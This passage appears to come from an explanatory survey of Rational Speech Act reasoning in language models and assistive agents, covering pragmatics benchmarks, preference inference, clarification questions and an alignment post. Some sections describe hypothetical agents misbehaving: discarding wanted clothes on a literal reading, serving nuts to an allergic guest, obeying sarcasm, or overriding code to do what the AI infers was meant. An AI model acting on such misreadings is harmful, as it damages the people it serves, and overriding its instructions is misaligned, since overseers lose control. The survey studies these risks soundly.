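The first task was a reference game with written descriptions of coloured shapes. GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, proposed descriptions of the target and judged which objects each one was true of. If no description ruled out all the other objects, the program had GPT-3.5 add detail to the best ones, up to five times. With four or eight other objects, this produced more distinctive descriptions than asking GPT-3.5 directly. Without the repeated rounds, it did worse than asking directly. One of the researchers checked the descriptions by hand and found that many already identified the target after one round. The system had kept adding detail because its truth judgements were wrong.

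The second task used sentences like "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die", which suggests something less direct than "Black Bart killed the sheriff". For each possible event, the system generated three ordinary ways to describe it. If one of these was simpler than the speaker's sentence, the system ruled the event out, because a speaker who meant that event would have used the simpler words. It then chose the likeliest remaining event. Across 15 stories with two options each, the system was right about 80% of the time for both kinds of sentence. GPT-3.5 alone nearly always chose the typical event, so it was almost always right on "killed" and almost always wrong on "caused to die". Adding the reasoning greatly improved accuracy on the unusual sentences but lowered it by about 20 points on the ordinary ones.

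The third task is the closest to nonliteral language. Betsy is asked how Alex's performance at a talent show went, and she replies, "Alex sang a song," or, worse for Alex, that he "produced a series of sounds corresponding roughly to the score of an aria". The system checks the reply against a list of Grice's maxims, picks the most plausible violation, proposes four explanations of what Betsy meant, and matches them to one of four given answers. Tsvilodub and colleagues ran it with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, and also replaced the maxims with other lists. On average, the odds of a correct answer rose by these factors, compared with asking the same model directly:

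| What the system checks the reply against | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Grice's maxims | 2.1 |
| The same expectations in more intuitive words | 1.8 |
| Nothing (it only proposes explanations) | 1.8 |
| Irrelevant statements, such as evidence that Paris is in France | 1.7 |

If a model got 70% right when asked directly, the maxims would raise that to about 83% and the irrelevant statements to about 80%. Most of the gain therefore came from proposing explanations before answering, and little from Grice's maxims. Mainly GPT-3.5 and Llama improved. GPT-4o, the strongest of the three, did about as well without the extra steps.

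Participants rated the models' explanations as about as natural as ones the researchers had written. The language models used as evaluators were less reliable. They judged well how typical an event was, but their judgements of truth and complexity depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, and GPT-3.5 flagged nearly every maxim as broken in nearly every reply. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that language models are good at proposing alternatives and making intuitive judgements, but poor at judging theoretical properties.

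The part about truth may already be out of date, since much more capable models have replaced GPT-3.5. The part about maxims may last longer, because participants' reports of which maxim a reply broke also varied little across kinds of reply. Natural alternatives aren't always useful. In the irony test of Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues, where most of the model's performance came from the prior, the generated alternatives were fluent but too literal to make the ironic remark a likely choice.

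### Conversations with more than one turn

These systems all handle one message at a time, and Anderson says in *Tell Me Everything You Know* that researchers have rarely used RSA for longer exchanges. But speakers choose their words differently when they know they will get another turn. In a game from *Planning, Inference and Pragmatics in Sequential Language Games* (2018), one player sees letters on a set of objects, the other sees digits, and they have to find the object with a particular letter and digit. A player may start with just "square" because she can add detail later if her partner needs it.

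*Collaborative Rational Speech Act* (Estienne, Zenou and colleagues, 2025) extends RSA to conversations like this, in which each person knows something the other doesn't. Each participant keeps a probability distribution over what the other might be seeing and updates it after every remark. In the paper's version of the game, Anna sees a letter on each card, Ben sees a 1 or a 2, and they take turns naming positions to find the card marked A1.

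Suppose there are two cards. Ben names a position where he sees a 1, or any position if he sees none, and chooses at random when he has a choice. Anna starts with four equally likely possibilities for his cards:

| What Ben may see | At the start | After he says "position 1" | After he says it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 2, 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
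| 2, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

She can learn from the repetition because a player with a free choice might have named the other position. A system that runs ordinary RSA afresh at each turn loses this information. In 500 simulated rounds, the extended model identified the card more often than every version without memory of earlier turns. When alpha was 1 or lower, all the recursive models ended up with uniform probabilities, as expected from the analysis by Zaslavsky and colleagues.

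Estienne and colleagues then tried the model on 65 conversations between a doctor and a patient, with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small language model, as the literal speaker. The average surprisal of the correct diagnosis was 3.29 for Llama alone, 2.86 with ordinary RSA and 2.19 with the extension. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct disease rose from about 0.04 to 0.11, which is still far too low for a usable diagnosis. The conversations came from templates, and the model needs a complete list of possible sentences for every turn.

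Das, Duff and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Ahead with RSA*, address a listener who is short of time instead of short of facts. Their system sends alerts to somebody who supervises a group of firefighting drones. It can say "Drone 4 battery level is low at 10%", "Battery low" or just beep, and a longer message delays the next one. The system estimates how much attention each message would draw to each problem and updates the operator's beliefs to match:

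$$b_t = a \times \text{truth} + (1 - a) \times b_{t-1}$$

In this formula, *b* is the operator's probability for a particular battery level, *a* is the attention an alert draws, and "truth" is 1 if that level is the real one and 0 otherwise. If the operator gives the real level a probability of 0.1, an alert that draws attention of 0.8 raises it to 0.82, and a beep that draws 0.3 raises it to 0.37. The system compares sequences of alerts by adding up how well the operator would understand the urgent problems at each moment. If the operator already expects high wind, the system can therefore keep the wind warning short and report the battery level sooner. In the comparison with simpler methods, planning ahead helped only when the system also had a realistic model of what the operator already knew.

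Das and colleagues use a fixed set of messages partly because they find neural models' output too wordy for this purpose. *PleaSQLarify* (2026) describes a tool that resolves ambiguous database questions step by step, based on the principle that people often begin with a rough description and refine it only if necessary. A harder problem arises when people don't share the meanings of words. In a human building task from *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026), participants call the same block different colours and have to resolve the disagreement as they build. Models that give everyone the same L0 can't represent this kind of disagreement.

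### Why so few of these systems exaggerate

Nearly all of these systems produce literal descriptions that rule out an alternative, such as another image, route or source sentence. SAGE's third task involves hints, but the system only interprets them. As Cohn-Gordon and colleagues point out, a neural S0 gives untrue captions some probability, which removes the zero probabilities that restrict the basic listener to literal meanings. But unlike the price model, these systems give the speaker no reason to say something untrue. The speaker's goal is always to identify the target, and its L0 has learned from captions that describe what is there.

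To complain about a kettle as people do, a system would need a listener model that infers feelings as well as prices, and a goal of conveying the feeling. It would also need more care than a captioner, because the speaker in the price model is not penalised if L0 believes that the kettle really cost 10,000 dollars. That is harmless while L0 is imaginary, but a system that re-ranks sentences by how annoyed they sound would choose the most extreme price, whether or not its real reader would recognise the exaggeration. The system would have to check each candidate sentence against a pragmatic listener, L1, before saying it.

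### What explicit reasoning still adds

Most of the large gains date from 2016 to 2020, when the comparison was with small networks that often weren't given the alternatives. Current language models receive the whole context and can compare possible wordings in their written reasoning. For interpretation, this seems to have removed most of RSA's advantage. GPT-4o gained little from SAGE, and adding RSA didn't significantly improve the guesses of the stronger models that Qiu and colleagues tested on Wavelength clues. The smaller gains for listeners in the 2017 instruction study fit the same pattern, since those listeners had also learned from people's own sentences.

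Speaking is different because the best wording depends on the particular listener, and there is no special reason to expect a general model to have learned it. In the Wavelength game, RSA's clues helped people guess better even when the language model had already reasoned in writing, so the calculation added something the written reasoning had missed. However, the system has to write many clues for each one it gives.

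Engineers can also inspect and replace a separate listener model. The drone system can use one model of a novice and another of an expert, and a developer can check which alternatives the system considered and why it rejected one. The benefit depends on how closely the listener model resembles the real audience. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues trained their judging network on different data from their speaker, and White and colleagues reserved a third of their data for the same purpose, because a speaker trained against a copy of itself can score well with sentences that mean little to anyone else.

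## Can an artificial agent infer what people want by reasoning this way?

When someone asks an agent to do something, her words are evidence about what she wants, just as "some" is evidence about how many cookies Alex ate. The agent can ask which goals would have led this person to make this request in this situation. The formula is the pragmatic listener's, with goals in place of states:

$$P_{L_1}(g \mid u, c) \propto P_{S_1}(u \mid g, c) \times P(g)$$

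Here *g* is her goal, which may be a single outcome or a set of preferences. The variable *c* is the situation, such as the available flights, and P(g) is the probability of the goal before she speaks. An agent that knows her preferences can also act for her later, when she has given no instructions.

### Which flight, and why

Suppose a traveller asks for "the JetBlue flight", which is also the only non-stop flight on the list. The agent thinks she is equally likely to care about the airline or about avoiding a stop. If she chose her words only to pick out the flight, "JetBlue" and "non-stop" would have worked equally well, so the agent learns nothing about which one she cares about. If she always names what she cares about, the agent can be certain it is the airline. If she is equally likely to choose her words in either way, she says "JetBlue" 75% of the time when she cares about the airline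 and 25% of the time when she cares about avoiding a stop, so the agent gives the airline a probability of 0.75.

Lin, Fried and colleagues built a model with this kind of speaker and tested it on a flight-booking game (*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, 2022). One player saw scores, hidden from her partner, for eight features such as price, airline and number of stops. She described the flight she wanted out of three, and her partner had to book it. In later rounds, the partner could either guess or ask for another description. Pairs of Mechanical Turk workers produced 2,568 descriptions in 813 games.

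The researchers then had the model infer the hidden scores from the descriptions and choose a flight from each of 1,000 new sets of three. It chose the best flight 59.1% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. A version that considered only which flight the speaker had asked for got 52.8%, and one that considered only how she described her preferences got 57.8%. A model that knew three of the eight scores exactly and nothing about the rest got 60.2%. The test used the 91 games in which the players had communicated best, so the figures are probably higher than they would be for typical players.

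Most of the gain over the first version came from the descriptions, but the chosen flights became more useful as the game went on. Speakers kept mentioning the same strong preferences, while each new choice gave evidence about all eight features. A version that always picked the better of the two sources would have reached 62.9% accuracy, so the model lost some accuracy because it could not always identify which kind of remark it had received.

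### Instructions and descriptions

In the mushroom task, a guide can tell a tourist which mushroom to take or explain what makes mushrooms valuable. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, showed that the better choice depends on how long the tourist will be on his own. They call the number of patches he will visit the horizon, H, and give the guide this utility:

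$$U(u) = \frac{1}{H} \, U_{\text{present}}(u) + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{H}\Big) \, U_{\text{future}}(u)$$

The first term is the value of his choice in the current patch, and the second is the average value of his choices over all possible patches. "Take the red spotted one" works perfectly in the first patch. But only a third of the 84 possible patches contain that mushroom, and if he picks at random in the others, his average over all 84 is 0.25. If the guide says "Green is +2" instead, his average is about 1.28, out of a possible 1.75.

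Sumers and colleagues had 99 people each advise 28 tourists who were visiting one, two or four patches. Almost all of them used both instructions and descriptions, favouring instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for those visiting more. An agent can therefore infer something about how many patches a guide has in mind from the kind of advice she gives. If she gives an instruction, she is probably thinking only of the current patch, so the agent shouldn't generalise far from what she said.

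The researchers compared agents by the average value of their choices over all patches after one piece of advice. An agent that took the advice literally got 0.79. Two that reasoned about the guide but assumed a fixed horizon got 0.83 and 0.91, one that knew the true horizon got 0.93, and one that inferred the horizon got 0.94. The advantage of inferring the horizon over knowing it is tiny but statistically significant, presumably because people didn't follow the theory exactly even when the researchers controlled the horizon.

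Participants also departed from the model by often giving a feature's true value, even when an exaggerated one would have led to better choices. An agent that expects this honesty could infer more from their words.

### Using actions as well as words

People often leave part of a request unsaid and let their actions convey it. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, an agent that uses both a person's words and her actions. In the main test, a person wants one of four gems, some behind locked doors that need a key of the same colour. She walks part of the way and says, for example, "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are three red keys.

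For each gem the person might want, CLIPS works out a good joint plan for the two of them. It estimates how likely her steps would be under that plan, picks out the actions in the plan that she might mention, and uses a language model to estimate how likely she would be to word them as she did. It multiplies these probabilities to get the probability of each gem, then takes the action with the lowest expected cost across all the gems. If two red doors fit her request and only one leads to both of the likely gems, it opens that one.

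CLIPS must not treat its own behaviour as evidence of the person's goal. Otherwise, because it has stood still so far, it would conclude that she wants a gem she can reach without help.

The results for 30 of these problems were:

| Who interprets the request | Probability given to the true gem | Precision of the help | Length of the plan, relative to CLIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
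| CLIPS, using only her words | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.26 |
| CLIPS, using only her actions | 0.31 | 0.43 | 1.68 |
| An agent that takes the request literally | – | 0.65 | 1.55 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | – |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | – |

Precision is the share of the chosen keys and doors that were correct. CLIPS's judgments about the gems also correlated at 0.93 with the average judgments of 100 participants. The comparison with GPT-4V, a model from 2023, is mainly of historical interest. It was also not quite even, because CLIPS had an exact model of the game and a complete list of the possible goals, while GPT-4V had a picture and the rules. Removing words or actions from CLIPS gives better evidence, because everything else stayed the same.

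CLIPS checks every goal, which isn't possible when people can want anything. Later systems use language models to propose the goals or to estimate how likely the words are. *Where and What* (2026), on systems that recommend products in conversation, uses a language model to simulate what a customer would say if she wanted a given item. *QuickLAP* (2025) skips that step because its developers consider it infeasible to model how people produce free-form remarks. It uses a language model to turn each remark into a proposed change to its estimate of the person's preferences, then combines this with her physical corrections. This is easier to build, but the system doesn't compare the remark with what else she could have said.

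### When the agent is wrong about the speaker

All of these inferences depend on the agent's model of the speaker. Suppose an agent that stocks a kitchen hears that Alex ate "some" of the cookies. If the speaker picks any true sentence at random, the probability that some are left is 0.67. An agent that assumes an alpha of 4 puts that probability at 0.94, so it underestimates the chance that the cookies are gone, at 1 in 18 instead of 1 in 3.

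The harm from misjudging the speaker depends on what the agent does next. Suppose the agent loses 10 points if the cookies run out and 1 point if it looks in the tin. It should then look whenever the chance that the cookies are gone is above 0.1. An agent that wrongly expects a careful speaker doesn't look and loses 3.3 points on average, 2.3 more than if it had looked. An agent that makes the opposite mistake looks when it doesn't need to, and loses only about 0.4 points more than if it hadn't looked. But if the agent loses 3 points for looking, the first mistake wastes 0.3 points and the second wastes 2.4.

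Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which mistake is worse in general. They studied robots that learn what somebody wants by watching her act. A literal person simply does what is best for her, while a pedagogic person chooses actions that will teach the robot. Each robot assumes one kind of person. In any game where person and robot share the same payoff, the four pairings rank as follows from best to worst, though neighbours may tie:

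1. Both are pedagogic.
2. The person is pedagogic and the robot literal.
3. Both are literal.
4. The person is literal and the robot pedagogic.

The proof shows that a literal robot with a pedagogic person never does worse than a pedagogic robot with a literal person. The pedagogic person adapts to the literal robot, so she does at least as well with it as the literal person does. The literal robot is the best response to the literal person, so the pedagogic robot does no better with that person. The pedagogic robot is the best response to the pedagogic person, so no other robot does better with her.

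This doesn't settle which robot to build, because the two mismatched pairs contain different people. A designer who doesn't know the person has to compare what each robot would lose with the same person, and either loss can be larger under the ranking, as in the cookie example.

One experiment used data from 60 people who crossed a grid with three colours of tile, each either safe or costly. Some played only for themselves, while others knew that a learner would watch them. A literal robot and a pedagogic robot each had to infer which colours were safe. As expected, the pedagogic robot did worse than the literal one with people who were playing for themselves. It also did slightly worse with people who were trying to teach, although that difference wasn't significant. About 30% of the would-be teachers fitted the literal model better, but in simulations this mixture lowered the pedagogic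 robot's performance by only about ten percentage points, too little to explain the result. People must have differed from the model in other ways too.

Giving the robot a mixed model that predicted people's behaviour better didn't help it infer what they wanted. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can predict behaviour better than another and still be worse at inferring what people want. However, their example assumes that two goals are equally likely when one is twice as common in the data. With the correct prior, the model that predicts better also infers goals better, so the example shows the harm of using a wrong prior.

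An agent can also remain uncertain about the speaker. If the kitchen agent thinks she is equally likely to speak at random or to have an alpha of 4, it assigns a probability of 0.22 to the cookies being gone. It then looks when the penalty for looking is 1 but not when it is 3, so it avoids the worse mistake both times. The same approach helped the horizon-inferring agent in the mushroom task. The grid results show that this works only if the real speaker resembles one the agent considers.

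### Orders that aren't orders

Misunderstandings can do more harm when language is nonliteral, because the literal and nonliteral readings can call for opposite actions. Suppose someone looks at an overfull wardrobe and tells a household robot, "Throw it all out." Before she speaks, there is a 2% chance that she wants an empty wardrobe, in which case she would say this half the time, and a 30% chance that she is just fed up with the mess, in which case she would say it one time in 20. After hearing her, the robot should put the probability that she wants an empty wardrobe at 40%. If the penalty is 100 points for throwing out clothes she wanted and 5 for ignoring a real order, the robot should obey only if it is more than 95% sure that she means it.

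Taking a literal demand as exaggeration can be as serious a mistake as taking exaggeration literally. A cooking agent that has learned to treat "no" and "never" as loose talk might interpret "not a single nut" as "hardly any nuts", which is dangerous if the guest has an allergy. The words alone don't show which meaning is intended, so the agent has to consider how plausible the literal demand is and how much harm each mistake would do.

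*Sarc7* (2025), a test of how language models handle sarcasm, warns that an assistant may carry out a sarcastic command. The three systems described above have no protection against this, because they assume that speakers want only to get something done or to describe their preferences. An agent that assumes speakers never want to vent has to interpret a complaint as a request, just as the price model without a separate affect goal interprets "10,000 dollars" literally. People exaggerate even when booking flights. One player in Lin and colleagues' game wrote, "i would never fly with delta and american!" In that game a low price can make up for a disliked airline, so an agent that took "never" literally could reject the flight the player would like best.

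### When to ask

The wardrobe robot could also ask. If a question costs 1 point, asking is better than doing nothing, which costs 2 on average, and much better than obeying, which costs 60. CLIPS couldn't ask questions. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, a paper that shares an author with CLIPS, describe a system called REVOIR that can. It uses a language model to propose possible intentions and score how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the answers a question might get, and asks only if:

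$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{answer}}\big[V_{\text{act}}(\text{after the answer})\big] - \text{cost of question and answer} > V_{\text{act}}(\text{now})$$

V_act is the expected value of taking the best available action. A question therefore has no value if every answer would lead to the same action, however uncertain the agent is. If the person can correct the agent afterwards, V_act also includes the value of trying again, minus a penalty for the correction. The agent may as well show search results without asking, because a bad list is easy to correct, but it has more reason to ask before taking clothes to the tip, because that mistake is hard to undo.

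In simulated cooking tasks where each user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model trained to ask useful questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a question-answering task where simulated users could correct answers, REVOIR, running on a small Llama model, was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total. Ordinary reasoning models asked for less clarification when they reasoned for longer. But language models played all the users, and REVOIR looks only one question ahead.

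The value of asking also depends on who is speaking. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) had three models from 2025 build structures from blocks for two speakers, Pia and Lisa, who both sometimes left out a colour or a number. The builder could always fill Pia's gaps from the previous step, but this worked for only 4 of Lisa's 12 incomplete instructions. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question took 5 off the score. Since asking guarantees a score of 5, a builder should ask whenever it is less than 75% sure, so it should rarely ask Pia and nearly always ask Lisa.

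| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Structures built correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

In a separate test, GPT-5.1 and Gemini gave clearly lower confidence ratings for Lisa's incomplete instructions than for Pia's, but they didn't use this difference when deciding whether to ask a question. In a version without scoring, people who asked any questions did so on 37% of trials with Lisa and 28% with Pia, even though nobody answered them.

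Prompts alone may not correct this. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models told to clarify either asked about every request or asked vague questions that didn't recover the missing information. Asking also helps some models more than others. On programming tasks with details removed, *LHAW* (2026) reports that being able to ask raised GPT-5.2's success rate by 22 points to 91%, but didn't improve Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of 79%.

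### Treating every instruction as a message

John Wentworth researches AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. His 2020 post, *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy*, took the idea further by proposing that an AI should treat everything people give it, including its own source code, as evidence of what they meant. If a programmer made a small mistake, the AI might then work out what the program should have done and do that instead.

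His example is a reference game. Alice has a red triangle, a blue square or a red circle, and can say only "My object is round", "My object is red" or "This is not a pipe". Bob reasons that she would have said "round" for the circle, so "red" means the triangle. "This is not a pipe", which is true of all three, must mean the square. Each round of his reasoning follows this formula:

$$P_{k+1}(X \mid M) \propto P\big(M \text{ maximises } P_k(X \mid M) \;\big|\; X\big) \times P_0(X \mid M)$$

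X is the object, M the message, and P₀ Bob's literal interpretation. This is an RSA listener who expects a perfect speaker, with an infinite alpha. With alpha at 1, L1 would give the triangle a probability of only 0.69 after "red". Wentworth uses the term "communication prior" for the assumption that Alice chose her words to communicate. He points out that this assumption doesn't determine a single code, because any mapping that respects the literal meanings works if both players know it. Starting from P₀ selects one of these codes.

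Wentworth writes that the idea solves "basically none of the core problems of alignment". The AI would still need a good enough model of how people communicate, since people don't think as many steps ahead as Alice. It would also need some way for a message to refer to human values at all, which he considers the biggest obstacle. He hopes to gain a "basin of convergence", where the AI can correct the remaining errors itself if the first version of the code and of the model of people is close enough.

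One commenter replied that researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley already used this technique. Inverse reward design, for example, treats the objective a designer writes down as evidence of the one she intended. The commenter doubted that an AI could learn desired behaviour directly this way, because there are many more possible behaviours than objectives and it would need far more data. Wentworth answered that people could narrow the possibilities by telling the AI early on that the behaviour they want roughly maximises some reward.

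Another objection was that this is essentially cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a robot share a reward that only the person knows. The hard part is still ensuring that the model of the person leads to the right conclusions about her preferences when she is irrational and no single model deserves full confidence. Wentworth largely agreed. He thought the main difference was that his AI could revise everything, including the assumption that people have a reward function. He also acknowledged that if the AI starts too far from what people meant, it has no fixed assumptions to rely on.

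This can easily happen in Bob's game. Suppose Alice has the circle but doesn't think of "round" and says "red". A literal Bob gives the circle a probability of 0.5 and could identify it from a second message. A Bob who expects a perfect Alice gives it zero, and under Bayes' rule no later message can raise that probability. Using a rougher, more human model of Alice, as Wentworth suggests, would avoid this as long as the model allows for the mistakes she really makes.
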